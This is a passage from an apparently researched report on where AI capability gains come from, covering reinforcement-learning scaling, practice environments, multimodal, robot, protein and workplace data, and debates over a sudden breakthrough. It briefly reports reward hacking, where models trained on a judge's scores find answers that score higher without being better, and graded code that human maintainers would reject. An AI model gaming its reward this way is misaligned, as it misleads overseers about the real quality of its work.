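Reinforcement learning started from such a small share of compute that developers could scale it up quickly. Khatri and colleagues report more than a tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar one between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pretraining. A tenfold increase from that level would raise total training compute by only about a third, but the next tenfold increase would more than triple it. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about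 as fast as a developer's whole compute budget. Some of the faster progress since 2024 may therefore come from an expansion that can't continue at the same rate.

This also helps explain Epoch AI's September 2025 estimate that GPT-5, released that August, had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model. GPT-4.5 was a very large model that relied mainly on pretraining, while GPT-5 appears to have been smaller, with much more of its training devoted to reasoning.

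A hypothetical developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 4 for reinforcement learning. For its next model, it halves both the number of parameters and the amount of text, which cuts pretraining to 25 units, and raises reinforcement learning to 40 units. Total compute falls from 104 to 65 units, even though reinforcement learning gets ten times as much. Each attempt at a task takes half as much compute with the smaller model, so the developer gets about 20 times as many attempts of the same length.

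Favoring extra reinforcement learning over extra pretraining makes sense only while it brings larger gains. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next generation of models to use more compute again. A fall in training compute from one model to the next can therefore accompany rapid progress, but it doesn't show that developers no longer need larger training runs.

### Practice problems as a kind of data

The model writes its own attempts, but somebody has to supply the problems and a way to check the attempts. Developers use the term "environment" for a set of tasks combined with a checker and a place for the model to act. A mathematics environment may contain only questions and their answers. A programming environment may include a copy of a software project, tools for editing it and tests the finished program must pass. An environment is a form of data because it determines which skills the model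 practises, much as a text collection determines which skills the model reads about.

Competition problems are cheap because people have already written them. Khatri and colleagues used a public set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Environments for ordinary work cost more. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes how Mechanize, a company that builds environments for AI developers, has one engineer spend a week building an environment that targets a single observed failure in a leading model. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, each environment would cost roughly $6,000 in labour. Ten thousand environments would take about 200 engineer-years and $60 million, which a large developer could afford but couldn't complete quickly.

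Practice problems also become less useful as the model improves. When a model gets every answer in a group right, all the scores are zero, as they are when every answer is wrong. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem that the model solved at least 90 per cent of the time, and this raised the performance ceiling. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that practice on problems no harder than those in the earlier training didn't help with harder ones. A developer therefore needs a continuing supply of problems whose difficulty rises with the model's ability.

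*Composition-RL* (2026) makes harder problems inexpensively by joining two existing ones so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40 to 69 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58 to 78 per cent for one with 30 billion. In principle, 53,000 problems could make 2.8 billion ordered pairs. That would provide a lot of practice in longer reasoning, but only on subjects the original problems cover.

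### Tasks that no program can check

A program can't easily decide whether an essay is persuasive or a business plan is sound. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes this kind of reinforcement learning as fundamentally limited to checkable tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming, and proposes learning from demonstrations instead. DeepSeek had already tried a partial solution for the full version of R1. It used 66,000 pairs of answers, judged by an AI model, to train another model to predict which answer in a pair would be more helpful. It then used those predictions as rewards.

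A model trained on a judge's scores may find answers that score higher without being better, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek saw signs of this when it trained for longer on such scores, so it used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. An imperfect judge becomes less useful the harder a model trains against it, whereas a model can make millions of attempts against a checker that compares numbers.

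Skills learned on checkable problems might still carry over to other work. Zhang and colleagues tested a modest version of this by changing the setting of their word problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning transferred the skill well, even to the hardest problems, when the new setting made up 1 per cent of the pretraining data, but failed to transfer it at 0.1 per cent or less. This is encouraging because large language models are pretrained on at least some text about most kinds of work, but both settings used the same arithmetic and had exact answers.

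Reed doubts that the gains spread far. He argues that if they did, developers wouldn't need so many environments built around particular failures. He also argues that most text about a job describes it without recording how someone did it. Direct practice is usually the quickest way to improve a skill, so developers would pay for these environments even if the gains spread fairly well, which weakens his first argument. His essay is openly opinionated and reports no experiment.

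Code that passes automatic grading may still not be good. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic grading accepts on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks. Scores on checkable tasks can therefore rise faster than the usefulness of the work.

Models have improved faster at mathematics and programming than at office tasks, where gains have been steady. This also fits the view that gains transfer poorly to other tasks, but doesn't prove it. A sudden general gain would need training on a skill that most other tasks depend on, such as planning or noticing one's own mistakes, and a checker good enough to reward that skill.

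## Video, robot, scientific and workplace data

Reinforcement learning works best on skills that a model has at least partly learned in pretraining, and models learn some skills poorly from text. The web has many instructions for folding a shirt, but they don't record how people's hands move. Video, robot logs, laboratory measurements and recordings of people at work could fill such gaps.

People make two claims about training a model on a new modality, meaning a kind of data such as text, images, sound or robot movements. The first is that it opens a new domain, as when records of robot movements let a model control a robot. To test this, researchers need to train models with and without the new data and compare them on tasks in that domain. The second is that it raises general ability, so that a model trained on video also reasons better in words. To test this, researchers need to train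 two models of the same size on the same text, add the new data for only one of them, and compare them on text-only tests. They also have to account for the extra compute and for the captions that come with most pictures, because captions are additional text.

If new data improves a model in only one field, it could transform an industry but barely raise the model's score on a broad index of ability. A sudden general gain would require the data to improve the model's abilities in other fields too.

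### A billion hours of video

Epoch AI counts an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens. At that rate, an hour of video is 108,000 tokens and a billion hours are 108 trillion, roughly a third of Epoch's estimate for usable human-written text. YouTube says people upload more than 500 hours of video to the site every minute, which adds up to about a billion hours every four years.

The figure of 30 is only a convention, because developers can cut an image into as many pieces as they like. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (Meta, 2026) uses 256 tokens per image. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,024, and *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 1,536. At one image a second, the same billion hours would come to about 900, 3,700 or 5,500 trillion tokens.

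Sound has the same problem. Aghajanyan and colleagues turned each second of speech into 50 tokens, or 180,000 an hour. A transcript of an hour's speech at 150 words a minute is about 11,000 text tokens. The audio version is about 16 times as long because it also records the voice, the rhythm and the noise in the room. Most of that doesn't help a model learn what the words mean, and video is even more repetitive than audio.

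A fairer measure of new data would be how much ordinary text it would take to improve a given skill equally. For skills that text already covers, that amount may be close to zero.

### Whether images and sound help with text

Aghajanyan and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how modalities interact. They trained more than 250 models on text, speech, images, code and molecules, alone and in pairs, and extended the Chinchilla formula to a model that learns two modalities at once:

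L = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − C + A/N^α + B/(D₁ + D₂)^β

L₁ and L₂ are the losses of two separate models, each trained on one modality. C is the most that training on both kinds of data together could reduce the loss. The last two terms are the loss added by making one network learn both, and they shrink as the model and the data grow. The modalities compete until the sum of these two terms falls below C, after which the combined model does better than the separate ones.

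For speech and text, the formula predicted that the benefit of training on both would outweigh the harm at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The researchers trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and the benefit did outweigh the harm, as predicted. This result isn't a reason to expect a sudden gain, because in the formula the harm shrinks smoothly and the benefit can't exceed C. The test also averaged the results for speech and text, so it doesn't show that training on speech made the model better with text.

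Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models from scratch on mixtures of images and text. Loss fell in proportion to C^−0.049, where C is training compute, compared with the C^−0.048 published for GPT-3. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different data, but it suggests that adding images doesn't improve the exponent, as it would need to for the gains to grow with scale.

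Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing the second claim. Wu and colleagues asked how much compute a model trained on text, images and captions needs to match the text loss of one trained on text alone. With 30 image-and-caption tokens for every 100 text tokens, it needed 16.9 per cent more compute in total. If the text-only model used 100 units of compute, the mixed model used about 90 on text and 27 on images and captions. Those 27 units therefore replaced about 10 units spent on text, so each was worth a little over a third of a text unit.

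Even that third probably came from the captions. In a follow-up with the same mixture, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained pairs of models on the same captions in the same order. The only difference was that one model received the images, while the other received a blank token in place of each piece of an image. Across six sizes, up to 3 billion active parameters, the difference in loss on ordinary text averaged 0.006 per cent, and average scores on 15 language benchmarks were about the same.

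The images did improve one group of text-only skills. Among the largest models, the one trained with images did better than the one trained without them, for most of training, on written problems about finding a position, navigating and planning moves. Its advantage in geometry and physical common sense was less consistent. The transfer is narrow and concerns the kind of information that pictures show and writers tend to leave out.

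### When modalities compete

Results from training on video are mixed. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on 520 billion tokens of text, either alone or with 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding raw video slightly improved the prediction of web text, while adding captioned images made it worse. They attribute the decline to the captions, which read quite differently from ordinary prose. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, every mixture did slightly worse than text alone.

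*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that both video and natural photographs did slight harm. Photographs raised perplexity by 0.075. If the baseline was near 15, as in similar models that Tong and colleagues trained, the loss rose by only about 0.005. Single-colour images, however, lowered perplexity by 0.211. A model can't learn much about the world from such images, so this improvement must come from some side effect of the training. The researchers conclude that easy data in one modality helps the other, while complex data competes with it for the network's limited capacity.

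Competition between text and images is partly a problem of model design. Tong and colleagues cut perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 by giving text and images separate parameters in some layers. That reduction was about ten times as large as the increase caused by photographs.

Training on text improves a model's vision much more than training on visual data improves its language. In the Meta study, adding text to a fixed amount of visual data improved results on every group of image tests. Tong and colleagues also found that a model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of other data beat one trained on 100 billion tokens of such questions. Similarly, with a budget of 200 billion tokens, a model predicted what a moving robot would see almost as well when navigation data made up 1 per cent of its training data as when the share was higher.

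This last result suggests one way gains could be abrupt. If general training has already given a model most of the abilities it needs in a new domain, a small amount of data from that domain may be enough to supply the rest. A developer could then go from no useful model in that domain to a decent one within a single training run.

These experiments all used models much smaller than commercial ones, and larger models might benefit more from images. But developers have trained commercial models on images for years, so the recent trend already includes part of any benefit.

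### Predicting video to control a robot

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* shows that training on a large amount of video can be useful in a new domain. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. The software hid parts of each clip, and the network predicted a numerical summary of what was missing. This is easier than predicting every pixel because the network can ignore details such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

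The researchers then froze that network and trained a second one, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms to predict how the summary changes after a given movement. Given an image of the goal, the system predicts the results of many sequences of movements and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to that image. The arm then moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the system plans again.

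The team tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. The system picked up and placed a cup in 80 per cent of attempts and a box in 65 per cent, with people supplying intermediate goal images for these longer tasks. When it only had to grasp the object, it succeeded 65 per cent of the time with the cup and 25 per cent with the box. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of such systems, planning one action took about 16 seconds, compared with about 4 minutes for a model that generates video. At 16 seconds each, ten actions would still take nearly three minutes to plan.

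More video improved accuracy only gradually. Increasing the number of clips from 2 million to 22 million raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 percentage point, while making the network more than three times as large raised it by 1.5 points.

Later systems have reported much better success rates than the methods they build on:

| System | Test | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
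| *D-JEPA* (2026) | Two tasks on a physical robot arm | 64% | 81% |
| *Slot-JEPA* (2026) | Four groups of robot-arm tasks | 35.2% | 86.1% |
| *JEPA-ICL* (2026) | 50 two-armed tasks | 24.6% | 37.4% |

These rates aren't comparable because the tasks differ. They also don't show what extra video can do. *D-JEPA* kept the same planner and changed how the system chooses between possible actions. *Slot-JEPA* reached 58.3 per cent by replacing only the part that predicts what happens next, and gained the rest by describing a scene as a set of objects. The 37.4 per cent rate in *JEPA-ICL* also shows that a robot that must do 50 different jobs is still far from reliable.

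*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) looked for the scaling law behind such systems by training models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters to predict the results of robot movements, and running more than 50,000 attempts at tasks. Prediction error fell with compute along a curve smooth enough to forecast the error of larger models, but some skills still appeared at a threshold. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10^22 FLOP could solve tasks that involved handling objects. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident after picking something up, while those with at least 2 billion parameters kept it closed. A small improvement in prediction can therefore determine whether a robot completes a task.

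### How much robot data exists

Robot data is scarce because someone usually has to operate a robot to produce it. Zholus and colleagues combined 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot and got 15,022 hours of video. Several cameras often film the same movement, so the video covers only 6,692 hours of action, about as many hours as one full-time employee works in three and a half years. By Epoch AI's convention, the video comes to 1.6 billion tokens. Llama 3 was trained on about nine thousand times as many tokens of text.

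Companies hold more robot data than is publicly available. Generalist AI, a robotics start-up, announced in November 2025 that it had trained a model called GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of data from real handling tasks, about 40 times the public total, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. It reported that a model's error in predicting the right movements fell along a power law as the training data grew. It also reported a threshold in model size, with models of about 1 billion parameters no longer benefiting from more data while those with 7 billion kept improving.

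If that holds up, more data improves robot models predictably, as it has for language models since 2020. But the evidence is Generalist AI's account of its own model. The company didn't release the dataset with its announcement, so outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment. A lower prediction error is also weaker evidence than success at jobs chosen by somebody else. RoboJEPA is easier to check because Meta has released the models and code. Its results support steady scaling with compute, and its main curve shows no jump, but it doesn't test what happens with 40 times the data.

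The variety of a robot's training data may matter as much as the number of hours. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, reported in 2025 that a robot performed better in unfamiliar homes when its training data covered more homes. A model trained on data from about 100 homes did nearly as well as one trained in the test homes. This result also comes from the company's own tests.

Recording people is cheaper than operating robots. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes Mecka AI, a two-year-old company that recruits people to wear sensors and film everyday activities such as making coffee or repairing equipment. It turns the recordings into training data for makers of humanoid robots. Investors recently put in $60 million and valued the company at $500 million. If it used half of the new money to pay people $20 an hour, it could buy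 1.5 million hours of recordings, more than five times Generalist AI's 2025 collection.

These hours aren't equivalent to hours of robot data, because a robot's gripper differs from a hand and video doesn't show how hard somebody is squeezing. Physical Intelligence found in late 2025 that its models gained much from videos of people only after training on sufficiently varied robot data. That would make the two kinds of data complementary, and it means capability could jump if a large stock of human recordings becomes useful once robot models pass some level of ability.

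### Proteins and genomes

Protein shape prediction is the clearest case of an abrupt gain from specialised data. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, teams predict shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the predicted chain is close to its true position.

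On the hardest proteins, the best team's typical score was around 40 in 2016 and a little under 60 in 2018, when DeepMind first entered the competition with AlphaFold. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored 87. That score came about a year earlier than it would have at the 2016 to 2018 pace, and decades earlier than at the pace of the decade before 2016, when the best scores hardly rose.

The data behind this jump had built up slowly. Scientists had been depositing protein structures in the public Protein Data Bank since 1971, and it held about 170,000 by 2020. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 each, replacing them would cost $17 billion. Biologists had also collected hundreds of millions of protein sequences from many species. Two amino acids that touch tend to change together over evolution, so paired changes in these sequences give clues to a protein's shape.

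Most of that data already existed in 2018, and the main change by 2020 was the method. AlphaFold 2 used a new network that processed the related sequences and the three-dimensional shape together. It also trained on a form of synthetic data, its own most confident predictions for about 350,000 further sequences. The case therefore suggests that a large, clean dataset can exist for years before somebody finds the right method, and that the gain then comes quickly. It does not support the broader claim that new data causes sudden gains.

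Protein structure prediction was also unusually suitable because it had three features that few subjects combine: a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, the shape can be measured, and CASP gave everyone the same blind test.

Little of the gain carried over to other tasks. AlphaFold 2 can't read a paper about proteins or plan an experiment, and its predictions reveal little about how a protein moves. In 2024 DeepMind extended the approach to a closely related problem, predicting the structures of proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules. The approach did not improve language models. Epoch AI left scientific measurements out of its data forecast partly because, it noted, data such as astronomical observations had not proved useful for training language models.

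Genome models show the same limits, even with far more data. Evo 2, released by the Arc Institute in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, close to the size of a language model's training set. It can often identify harmful mutations in human genes without training on labelled examples. But its developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, to reduce the risk of misuse, and the model performs poorly on those viruses despite its training on trillions of letters from other organisms.

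### Recordings of skilled work

As Reed argues, text about a job rarely records how somebody did it. A published audit, for example, contains the conclusions but not the spreadsheet the auditor distrusted or the phone call that settled the matter.

Developers pay experts to fill such gaps in coverage. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to help teach its models to build financial models. At that rate, 1,000 hours of recorded work in each of about 900 occupations would cost $135 million, which the largest developers could easily afford. If each hour yielded 10,000 tokens of notes, edits and explanations, the collection would total only 9 billion tokens, so its value would come entirely from what it covers.

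Experts can also write rules that let software do most of the labelling. 姚 describes how Snorkel AI, a company that sells ready-made training data, worked with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center to find patients with HER2-positive cancer. Specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records, then checked and refined them using 3,200 records labelled by experts. The resulting model was right 93 per cent of the time. Demand seems strong, since 姚 puts Snorkel AI's value at over $3.5 billion, three times its value a year earlier. But this kind of data is very specific, as the eight rules were written for only one diagnosis.

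Law limits the supply of workplace data more than price does. An employee's files usually belong to the employer and often contain clients' secrets or personal information. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real work from past and present jobs, after removing anything confidential. Contractors must therefore judge what is confidential, and a mistake could expose them and OpenAI to a lawsuit. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine and education, to train them on relevant and representative data and document its origin. Recordings bought with clear consent should meet these requirements more easily than pages copied from the web.

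A good set of recordings could quickly improve AI performance in one occupation, but developers would have to repeat the effort for each of the others unless the recordings taught a skill common to many jobs, such as navigating unfamiliar software.

### Data from deployed agents

AI agents, which use software to carry out tasks for people, produce logs of their work. A log contains the request, each action, the result and often the user's correction. These logs cost almost nothing to collect and reflect what people actually want done.

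The agent's own actions are synthetic data and share its weaknesses. The useful new information is whether the user accepts the work, fixes it or gives up. In 2025 the maker of Cursor, a programming tool, used this signal to retrain the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, rewarding suggestions that people accepted. It reported that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The gain was useful and quick but confined to one feature. Longer jobs give a weaker signal, because a user may accept a report and discover a mistake in it weeks later.

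Contracts keep much workplace data out of training. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, and most skilled work happens in businesses. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking individual users whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, but the change didn't apply to its commercial services. Developers' terms also generally forbid customers from using a model's output to build a competing model.

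Agent logs could speed up progress if better agents attracted more users, whose corrections then made the agents better. But logs are most plentiful for tasks that agents already do well enough for people to hand over. If a hospital doesn't trust an agent to adjust patients' medication, it produces no logs of agents doing so, and a developer that wants to teach that skill still has to pay doctors to demonstrate it.

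## The case for and against a sudden gain from an undiscovered method

Most new kinds of data would help mainly in the field they come from. A broader jump could come from a better way of learning that nobody has found yet. Anyone who expects such a jump has to accept four claims:

- There is a learning method that needs far less data than the ones developers use now.
- Somebody will find it fairly soon.
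- It will work on existing chips and data.
- Its finder will go from a weak system to an extremely capable one before other groups notice and catch up.

If the four claims were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be 6 per cent. But the claims are linked, because a very simple method would probably also need little computing power to run and be quick to perfect.

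### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues for all four in detail in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). "Foom" is forum slang for a very fast rise in AI ability.

Byrnes believes the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs more or less one learning method throughout, in about 100 million repeating units that start out without knowledge. The whole design has to fit in the genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and computers. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which nobody has worked out and which language models lack.

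In his view, language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but leaves them with no clear way to go beyond what people already know. He expects, for example, that they will never start a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He states this belief in the essay without arguing for it.

A brain-like system would be more like AlphaZero, which had no human games to copy. It would have to work everything out for itself, so it would look unimpressive for a long time. Byrnes thinks that by the time it could do valuable work that language models can't, it would be close to superintelligence, the ability to figure things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. Any obstacle to superintelligence that he can imagine would already have stopped the system from becoming useful. Its developers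 could then add more simulated neurons, run it faster and make copies.

| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Time until the new method arrives | Probably 5 to 25 years |
| Compute to train a system of human-level ability | A thousandth of what language models used in 2022 |
| Research needed between the first impressive results and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for the same step | 0 to 2 years |

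For comparison, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, has AI researchers putting in millions of person-years over the same step.

Byrnes takes GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP as his reference for 2022, so a thousandth of that would be 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Ten H100s, a common data-centre chip, could do that in about two months at 40 per cent of their top speed. At $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost less than $30,000, which tens of thousands of groups could afford.

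His scenario doesn't depend on AI improving itself. He also doesn't expect a product launch to warn the public, because such a cheap project wouldn't need revenue and its engineers would rather work on the next improvement. He acknowledges that the dates are uncertain, and his compute estimate depends on his views about what the brain computes, which he sets out elsewhere.

### Whether such a method exists and is close

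The brain is good evidence that some learner can do far more with less data, but nobody knows how much of that efficiency a computer could match. A sceptic in the comments on Byrnes's essay doubts that anything large is missing from current methods. He cites Beren Millidge, who knows both neuroscience and machine learning and thinks that machine learning researchers have already discovered much of how the cortex works. The sceptic also argues that several newer network designs, such as Mamba and xLSTM, have matched the Transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. But researchers trained all these networks in much the same way, by having them predict text, so their similar performance is little evidence about a different way of learning.

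A common objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in very profitable technologies. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and points out that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, despite a $1 million prize. The examples show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time. They don't make it likely that AI researchers have overlooked one, or give any reason to expect its discovery in the next decade rather than the next century.

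Another commenter makes this last point about neuroscience, an old field that still hasn't found the brain's learning method. The best reply is that many groups will be able to afford experiments at the scale of a human life for the first time. A human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, by one rough estimate. A participant in the same discussion put the price of that much computation at about $200,000, falling to around $30,000 within five years. Even so, the person who made this argument gave only about a 20 per cent chance of AI with general human-level ability within ten years if current progress fizzled out.

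### Whether the first version would be any good

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most detailed objection in the comments. He accepts that a new method might replace today's, but expects its first version to be poor. That version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts. By the estimate above, that is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 15 times what GPT-4 used. Only a large developer could train such a system, and this would happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

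Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with language models, which would blend its gains into the existing trend. Byrnes doubts that learning by imitation, as language models do, would help, because a person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, while a language model learns to produce the same remark in the same situation. He thinks building this habit into a brain-like system would hinder understanding.

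Greenblatt has the stronger argument. A mixture can smooth out progress without being ideal, as long as it becomes useful before the pure method does. This happened in Go, where DeepMind trained the original AlphaGo on human games before finding a way to train without them.

Another argument for gradual progress comes from evolution, which works through small changes that mostly have to be useful when they appear. The brain's learning method should therefore consist of several parts that each help on their own. If there are 20 parts, researchers who find five should get something a little better than before, and their rivals would notice the improvement.

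One reply is that engineers may discover the parts in a different order. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that moves until the last piece is in place, even though inventors developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked. Byrnes himself replies that the early parts would produce nothing language models can't already do, so few people would care about them. This makes his view hard to test. If he is right, the research will stay obscure and its results unimpressive until shortly before the method is complete, but it would look the same if no such method existed.

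AlphaZero gives some idea of how quickly a system might pass through the human range. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. How long that increase would take depends on how much compute the first good version needs. If it needed ten chips, the developer could rent 3,000 almost immediately. If it already filled the largest data centre, and compute grew fourfold a year, the increase would take about two and a half to four years. The dispute over a sudden gain is therefore largely about how efficient the first working version would be. Greenblatt acknowledges that data centres built for language models would shorten the wait, since developers could use them for the new method.

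A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* takes a position in between. He expects software alone to bring a 10- to 1,000-fold improvement before slow, expensive hardware changes limit further gains. He worries most about a roughly hundredfold improvement over 6 to 12 months, much slower than the few days in some older scenarios.

### Whether others would notice

Researchers usually try a method at small scale first, so signs of a breakthrough should appear before the big training run. Ideas also spread as researchers share them, change employers and read the same papers. Reasoning models, for example, spread from OpenAI to DeepSeek within months. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, a January 2026 paper discussed below, notes that two other papers had independently proposed the same basic method. One of those papers shares an author with it, so the three weren't entirely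 separate, but several groups were clearly able to come up with the idea at about the same time.

Secrecy could delay the spread of a new method. A company that found a much better one would have good reason to keep it quiet, and the cheap training run Byrnes describes wouldn't show up in chip orders. But he expects the discovery to come from researchers who publish their experiments, which makes a long secret lead less likely.

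Some of the largest past gains barely showed in small experiments. The first people to discover the value of a method like this would probably work at a large developer, which makes a breakthrough by someone with few resources less likely. But the first full-scale run could surprise even the people running it.

A commenter on *Eli's shortform feed*, Eli Tyre's page on the forum LessWrong, gave rough probabilities for how very powerful AI might arrive. He put about 10 per cent on a large breakthrough, at some point, taking AI there from a much lower level within a single month. He put about 40 per cent, with a lot of uncertainty, on its arriving during a period when a method less than a year old had substantially sped up progress, perhaps only briefly.

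He reasoned that new methods usually start out bad and improve, and that small-scale testing makes progress smoother. His main example was reasoning models, which he considered the largest publicly known breakthrough of the previous year and a half, but which still developed gradually. He also noted that companies start big training runs only occasionally, which can make progress less smooth. These are one person's judgements, not based on any calculation. Still, 10 per cent seems reasonable for a route that has to satisfy all four claims, and it is far too high to ignore.

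### What a gain is worth in years

The number of years of progress that a gain represents depends on how fast methods were already improving:

years = ln(gain) / ln(yearly rate of improvement)

A sudden gain in efficiency looks like a bigger break when the usual trend is slow. If efficiency normally improves threefold a year, a tenfold gain equals ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1 years of normal progress. At 1.57 times a year, the combined rate in the September 2026 experiment on small models, it equals 5.1 years.

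But better methods are only part of the trend. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers often multiply training compute by the gain in compute efficiency to get "effective compute". If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold.

| One-off gain | Years of better methods, at 1.57 times a year | Years of better methods, at 3 times a year | Years of total progress, at 12 times a year |
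|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 times | 5.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 times | 10.2 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 times | 15.3 | 6.3 | 2.8 |

On these assumptions, a tenfold gain would equal two years of work on methods but fall just short of the one-year bar for a level jump. Reaching the bar would take a 12-fold gain, which is more than Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the Transformer.

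There is some reason to doubt the threefold rate. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, Byrnes argues that little can be concluded from the agreement between three estimates, in which the cost of a given level of performance halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two of them concern training and are, in his view, misleading for different reasons. The third concerns the cost of running a model, which has fallen mostly because developers distil their best models into smaller ones. In a July 2026 addition to *Foom & Doom 1*, he says that any long series of efficiency gains in language models comes from their reliance on data and compute, so it wouldn't be a guide to progress in brain-like AI.

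The conversion also assumes that a gain is the same at every scale and on every task, which earlier results contradict. It can't assign a value to the kind of system Byrnes has in mind, which can do something the old method couldn't do with any amount of compute.

### How a jump becomes a faster slope

Suppose the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 16 points a year, a new record model appears every six months, and scores keep pace with effective compute. A tenfold gain would then add about 15 points. If a developer applied the whole gain to its next model, the record would rise by 23 points in one release instead of the usual 8, a jump that would be obvious to anyone following the index.

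Now suppose the developer gets a quarter of the benefit in each of the next four models. It might use the method only in post-training at first, then find better settings, then redesign the network around it. The record would rise by about 12 points with each release, or 23 a year, for two years, and then by 16 a year as before. The total gain would be the same, but the chart would show a steeper slope instead of a step. During those two years, outsiders couldn't tell whether the pace had changed permanently.

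The second pattern seems more typical, and reinforcement learning followed it as developers expanded its use from one model to the next. Competition spreads a gain out further because rivals adopt a method at different times and use it less well at first. A sudden jump requires a method that works nearly at its best when a developer first uses it in a large training run.

### Learning from experience

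In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, propose that AI agents learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years, rather than from human data. The rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as pupils' exam results for a tutoring agent or a user's heart rate for a health assistant.

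One example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a language a program can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more through practice. Together with a geometry system, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

A proof checker gives reliable feedback in seconds, but most real-world tasks don't. A health assistant that has to wait three months to see whether its advice worked gets four results a year from each user. A million users would supply four million results a year, but diet, illness and luck would affect all of them. AlphaProof is also weak evidence about long, untidy tasks, because it shows how much a system can do with a perfect checker, which reasoning models had already demonstrated.

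Silver and other DeepMind researchers have also tried to automate the search for new methods. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), they had a program adjust the rule by which many game-playing agents learned, favouring changes that led to better play. The resulting rule beat hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games and worked well on games not used in the search. If a similar search found a better learning rule for language models, that rule could bring a general gain. But video games run quickly and provide a score, and each step of such a search with large language models would take far more computing power.

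### Continual learning and self-distillation

Developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it, whereas people keep learning all their lives. A model can use new information in its context, the text it is processing, but it doesn't retain that information once the context is gone. Continual learning means updating the parameters as the model encounters new tasks and facts. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages older abilities.

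Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model as both teacher and student. As the student, the model sees only a question and writes an answer. As the teacher, it also sees an expert's example answer, and it works out how likely each of the student's tokens would be with that help. In one way of describing the method, each token earns a reward:

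reward = ln(probability with the example / probability without it)

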